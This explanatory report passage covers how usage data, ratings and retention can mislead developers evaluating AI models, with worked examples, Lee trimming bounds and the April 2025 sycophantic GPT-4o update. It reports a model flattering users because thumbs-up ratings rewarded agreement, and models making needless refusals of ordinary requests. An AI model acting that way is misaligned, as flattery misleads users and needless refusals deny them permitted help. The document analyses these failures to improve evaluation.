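Here the measure is 4, which exceeds the limit of 2 × 0.63 / 0.37, or 3.4. If one group gains a surplus by chance, that surplus therefore grows until the system serves mainly that group. In a simulated classification task, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds one had almost disappeared from the data.

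Some feedback loops reduce errors over time. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a recommender that kept receiving accurate new information about users' interests eventually corrected its initial bias. When the system instead learned only from items it had recommended, its data soon represented one group well but took much longer to represent the other.

### Protecting groups that are disappearing

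Hashimoto and colleagues propose a training method that gives more weight to people for whom the model makes large errors. It ignores errors below a cut-off and squares the amount by which the others exceed it. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete system. People retyped tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. When African-American English was the minority dialect, the method raised median satisfaction for those tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. The results for Standard American English were slightly worse. The researchers assigned the tweets at random and calculated long-term use from the survey answers, so they didn't observe people leaving.

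The method gives more weight to large errors, but only if the data includes them, so it can protect a small group only if its members still report problems. It may also give too much weight to faulty data or to data from people trying to manipulate the system, because either can look like data from a poorly served minority.

People who leave one system may go to another, and then each developer learns from a different audience. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. On new survey questions that divide the parties, the paired models gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of model.

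In a smaller test, giving both models feedback from the general population instead of their own audiences reduced the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. In a simulation of 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models, small initial differences grew if users cared enough about political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback. Randomly reassigning the feedback among the models largely eliminated the differences.

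The 90% split was deliberately extreme, and the study didn't test whether the differences it produced would make real people switch models. Pooling feedback also wouldn't help people who give no feedback to any model.

### Rules for handling blanks

Before training, a developer should write down what each kind of blank is worth and what the model could gain by producing more of them. This includes any examples that the software discards automatically. A coding assistant's list might look like this:

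| Blank | Value in training | What the model might learn | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion shown | 0 | To suggest too little | Reactions to a random sample of withheld suggestions |
| Broken tool call | Same as a failed attempt | To avoid tools even when it needs them | Success on tasks that need tools |
| Clarifying question | Score of the edit that follows, minus a small charge | To prefer questions that users are likely to answer | Questions that get no reply |
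| User leaves without reacting | Excluded from training | To make failures harder to notice | Follow-up with a random sample of these users |

Developers should then track how often each kind of blank occurs, by type of action and by group of users. A rise in broken calls from 2% to 4% of all tasks could mean a rise from 2% to 22% on the hardest tenth of tasks and no change on the rest. Developers who don't know users' ages or backgrounds can still compare languages, devices, and new and long-standing accounts. They should also track how many people remain in each group, because the response rate can stay steady while the group shrinks.

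The developer needs data whose selection doesn't depend on the model. It could choose 500 requests at random each week before the model responds, have people judge every result, and keep these judgments out of training. The margin of error on the share of good results would be about four percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, it would be about 14 points, so the developer should sample small groups more heavily and weight the results to match each group's true share of requests. People who have stopped using the system won't appear in this sample, so the developer would have to contact them from a list of past users.

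## Judging an AI system's behaviour by who uses it and who stays

Developers also use the records they train on to decide whether a new model behaves well enough to release. They look at how many raters approve of it, how many users come back (retention) and how many people or organisations start using it (adoption), but all three figures can rise while the model gets worse.

### When ratings reverse a ranking

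Suppose a developer gives model A to 10,000 randomly chosen users and model B to another 10,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 (70%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Satisfied users who rate | 700 (10%) | 720 (12%) |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 300 (10%) | 180 (4.5%) |
| Approval among raters | 70% | 80% |

Model B has the same log as the assistant in the earlier examples. It satisfies fewer people than A but scores ten points higher, mainly because so few of its dissatisfied users leave a rating. In odds,

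odds of approval among raters = odds that a user is satisfied × k,

where k is again the number of times likelier a satisfied user is to rate than a dissatisfied one. For A this is 2.33 × 1, and for B it is 1.5 × 2.67, or 4. B would outscore A at any k above 1.56, however many users the developer added. Dividing the thumbs-up by all users, as Nosko and Tadelis did for eBay sellers, doesn't help here either, since B still leads by 7.2% to 7.0%.

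### Satisfaction after the unhappy users leave

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 daily users. It satisfies 600 of them 90% of the time and the other 400 only 40% of the time, for an average of 70%. If 300 of the second group then leave, the average among the remaining 700 rises to 83%, although the chatbot serves none of them better than before.

The developer can avoid this mistake by keeping the original 1,000 people in the denominator. On an average day the chatbot used to satisfy 700 of them, and now it satisfies 580. Some people leave because they have finished what they came to do, so it also helps to report how often the chatbot satisfied the leavers while they were still using it. Here it satisfied them 40% of the time, which suggests that most of them left for some other reason.

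Engagement depth, one of Meta's measures for its AI characters, has the same weakness. Nie and colleagues calculate it by dividing total engagement by the number of users who engaged at all. Suppose 250 people send 40 messages a week each and another 250 send four each, for an average of 22. If 150 of the light users stop, the average rises to about 30, even though nobody sends more messages. Meta's other measure, engagement breadth, would fall because it averages over everyone in the test group and counts inactive people as zeros. Comparing the two would reveal the problem, at least for people who leave during a seven-day test.

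Retention also depends on the users themselves. Zhu and colleagues measured how varied people's phrasing was in their first few chatbot sessions, on a scale where identical wording scores 0. Each increase of 0.01 was associated with about 5% to 6% more days of use. A chatbot that attracts experimenters could therefore keep its users longer than a better one that attracts people in a hurry. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became about as varied as a beginner's. A comparison made in the first week after a switch may thus partly measure people getting used to the new model.

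Adoption is weaker evidence about behaviour because people often adopt a system before they know how it behaves. An employer can add 5,000 users in a day by buying licences for staff who may have had no say. Adoption figures also vary with who counts as a user, as the business surveys showed.

### What random assignment settles

If a developer randomly assigns users to version A or version B of a model, the two groups start out alike on average. If the developer then records an outcome for everyone, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the versions. Return visits can be compared this way because a user who doesn't come back is recorded as having made zero visits. Satisfaction ratings can't be if users are able to skip the question. Users decide whether to answer after seeing different versions, so those who rate A may not be like those who rate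 B.

Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated this problem at Google. They randomly split 10,000 imaginary users between two versions that satisfied people equally well. In the first version 15% of users answered the survey, and in the second 9% did. In both groups, willingness to respond was related to satisfaction. On average over 5,000 runs, the first version appeared seven points better.

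The researchers then tried to correct the gap using the two user characteristics that affected both satisfaction and response. A regression that predicted the missing answers removed nearly all the error on average, but a typical single run was off by about six points. When the researchers gave it only distorted versions of the two characteristics, the typical error was ten points, worse than making no correction. A method that reweighted respondents to make the groups look alike did better, with typical errors of about three points. In a real test, the developer wouldn't know whether the recorded characteristics were the right ones.

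We learn very little about overall satisfaction with models A and B from random assignment alone. If we assume nothing about the silent users, A could satisfy between 7% and 97% of people, and B between 7.2% and 98.2%. B's satisfaction rate could therefore be anywhere from 90 points lower than A's to 91 points higher.

### Lee's trimming bounds

In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, the economist David Lee (2008) showed how to narrow such ranges when an experiment changes whose outcomes are observed. He studied Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. A lottery decided which applicants could enrol, but only people with jobs had wages to compare, and the programme itself affected who had a job. Similarly, a new model can affect who leaves a rating.

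Lee's method compares the versions only among people who would respond to either. For A and B, it works as follows:

1. Assume that everyone who would rate B would also rate A. B's 900 raters are then all people who would rate either model.
2. Because of random assignment, A's group should also contain about 900 such people. The other 100 of A's 1,000 raters would not have rated B.
3. Nobody knows which 100 those are. If all of them gave a thumbs-up, removing them leaves 600 positive ratings out of 900, or 66.7%. If all of them gave a thumbs-down, it leaves 700 out of 900, or 77.8%.
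4. B's approval is 80%, so B leads by between 2 and 13 points among people who would rate either model.

These bounds don't account for chance. With 10,000 users per model, adding the margins of error widens the range for B to between 6 points behind and 18 points ahead, so the developer can't be confident that B leads even in this group.

The result also applies to only 9% of users. Another 1% would rate A but not B, and 90% would rate neither, so the experiment contains no pair of ratings from these users that could show which model they prefer. In this example, we know that A satisfies about 70% of them and B satisfies 58%, so A is better for the great majority.

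The first step assumes monotonicity, which means that switching from B to A can make people start rating but can't make anyone stop. This is easy to doubt, since somebody who loves B and finds A adequate might rate only B. Lee points out that the assumption can't be tested with the data on who responded and what they said. Without it, A's raters and B's raters could be entirely different people whenever the two response rates add up to less than 100%. Here they add up to 19%, so there would be no bounds.

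Job Corps turned out to violate the assumption. Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, found that the programme made some people more likely to have a job and others less likely. Semenova's version of the method lets the direction differ between groups, as long as the analyst can identify them from facts recorded before the experiment. Suppose the developer splits the ratings of A and B by whether the user is a programmer:

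| | A's ratings (positive) | B's ratings (positive) | B's lead after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 400 (300) | 500 (430) | 7.5 to 25 points |
| Everyone else | 600 (400) | 400 (290) | −27.5 to 22.5 points |
| Both groups | 1,000 (700) | 900 (720) | −10 to 24 points |

Programmers rate B more often than A, so the developer trims B's ratings in that group and A's in the other. The totals are the same as before, but B's lead of 2 to 13 points disappears because it depended on an assumption that was false for programmers. Splitting the data can also narrow the bounds if the same version is rated more often in every group and satisfaction differs a lot between groups.

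The method is more useful when the two groups' response rates are close. Four years after the Job Corps lottery, 61% of the programme group and 57% of the comparison group had wages. Lee trimmed about 7% of the programme group and found an effect on wages of between −1.9% and 9.3%. Filling in the missing wages with extreme values instead gave a range of −75% to 80%.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had a larger gap between groups. On one task, the analysis trimmed 23.7% of the comparison group's results. The estimated effect was −4.96, and both bounds, −7.01 and −3.34, were also negative. On a second task, trimming 29.3% turned an estimate of 0.77 into a range from −1.58 to 1.90, so the effect could have been good or bad. The paper adds that monotonicity was less clear-cut for that task. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto,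 2023) proposes a weaker, probabilistic form of the monotonicity assumption for such cases.

Developers who can still reach their users have a better option, which is to ask a random sample of silent users of both models.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company trusting favourable usage data too much. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

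Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good too, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

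Return visits apparently gave the same result. The Decoder, citing a New York Times report, says that a version known internally as HH won the tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too flattering.

OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Thumbs ratings were one of the new rewards in training, so a test that counted thumbs was partly checking whether the model had learned to get them. The tests also covered too short a time. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting a job may be pleased that afternoon but regret the decision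 a month later.

Misleading feedback probably contributed more to the problem than missing feedback did. Since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, the ratings could have favoured flattery even if every user had rated every answer. Missing feedback may have made this worse, for instance if people who found the model cloying left without giving a thumbs-down. But OpenAI hasn't published response rates for the two versions, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much. The most important gap was that nobody had been asked to judge whether the model was agreeing with people when it shouldn't.

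OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, and that it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Returning over months is better evidence of usefulness than a click, but people may also return to a system because it always agrees with them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 the same month, many users objected. Zhu and colleagues note that some had valued GPT-4o's effusive style and felt they had lost a companion. A retention figure would have counted their attachment in GPT-4o's favour.

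OpenAI also planned an extra test phase for users who opt in to give feedback. That should produce more detailed comments, though from people who like giving feedback. The more promising changes were to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the user tests look good.

### Good behaviour that users dislike

Users can punish good behaviour as well as reward bad behaviour such as flattery. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 requests are for something a chatbot should refuse, such as help getting into an ex-partner's email. If 90% of those users would approve of an answer and 10% would approve of a refusal, a model that always helps gets 160 more approvals than one that refuses these requests. Its overall approval rate is 1.6 percentage points higher because it does the wrong thing, and getting more users to give ratings wouldn't change that.

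Users may also give a thumbs-down to an answer that corrects them, for example by saying that antibiotics don't cure colds. Meta found that users often leave clarifying questions unrated, so a developer should judge the whole exchange rather than each reply separately.

A low rating doesn't show that a model was being principled, though. Many refusals are mistakes, and users are right to resent them. Nie and colleagues tracked preachy answers and false refusals, in which the model declines an ordinary request. They reduced false refusals from over 20% to under 5% on prompts drawn from users' conversations. Both measures relied on annotators and AI judges, rather than users, to judge the answers.

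A developer can't tell needless refusals from warranted ones by counting them. If a new version cuts refusals from 300 to 120, it may have stopped 180 needless ones, or 100 needless ones and 80 that it should have kept. Its ratings would probably improve in both cases. To find out which happened, the developer could give reviewers a random sample of requests that either version refused, without showing them the ratings, and ask whether each refusal was warranted.

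### People affected by a system they never use

Some people affected by an AI system can't appear in its usage data because someone else is the user. Suppose a group of landlords use an AI tool to screen 1,000 applicants for flats. The tool rejects 600, including 90 who would have been good tenants. The landlords rate it highly because it saves them hours and they never meet the people it rejected. The applicants can't rate the tool and may not know it exists.

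Complaints reveal only part of the harm. If 12 applicants appeal and the landlords accept that nine were right, the recorded error rate is nine in 600 rejections, or 1.5%, when the true rate is 15%. An independent reviewer who checked 200 of the rejections at random would find about 30 mistakes, which gives an estimated rate of 15% with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Ordinary conversations have the same gap. If a chatbot encourages a user to cut off a sister after one quarrel, the user may give it a thumbs-up, but the usage data won't include the sister's view. A developer can't survey everyone users talk about, but it can have reviewers read a sample of such conversations with the absent person's interests in mind. For tools that make decisions about people, the developer should start by listing those people, who will often far outnumber the users.

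### The case for usage as evidence

Despite these problems, usage shows things that other evidence misses, because it covers what people really do with a system, including tasks that no test designer thought of. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's offline tests, but the company recognised the problem within two days of full release by monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. Meta learned from a week of real use that version 12 of its characters was a failure.

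Usage is also hard to fake for long. A developer can train a model to do well on a published test, but it is much harder to get thousands of accountants to keep using a tool that gets their sums wrong. Reminders and defaults can inflate return visits, but developers can check for this by switching the reminders off for a random group.

Finally, some usage involves choices that require money or effort. Paying $20 a month for a model, or building a business process around it and keeping that model after a cheaper rival appears, is much stronger evidence than a thumbs-up that the model is useful to the person paying. eBay's experiment with search rankings relied on this kind of choice by measuring whether buyers bought again.

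This argument is strongest when users can tell whether the result is good, are free to leave, have somewhere else to go and bear the consequences themselves. A programmer choosing between two code editors meets all four conditions fairly well. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can't tell whether the answer is good, and when a landlord uses an AI system to screen tenants, the applicants bear the consequences. For those uses, high retention mainly shows that the system is convenient or convincing.

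### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation that relies on usage should include:

- The number of people who could have used each version, the number who did, and how the developer decided who got which version.
- The response rate for each version, broken down by task and type of user, with the exact wording and placement of the rating request.
- Bounds on satisfaction among all users, followed by any narrower estimate and the assumption behind it.
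- For a comparison based on ratings, the trimming bounds with their margins of error, the reason for believing monotonicity, and the share of users to whom the result applies.
- Retention as a share of everyone who started, the length of the follow-up, and how satisfied the leavers were before they left.
- Any signal that the developer used both to train the model and to test it.
- Independent judgments of refusals, corrections, clarifying questions and flattery, from people who haven't seen the users' ratings.
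- The people the system affects who don't use it, and how the evaluators learned what happened to them.
- Evidence that pointed the other way, including testers' doubts, and the results that the developer had agreed in advance would stop the release.
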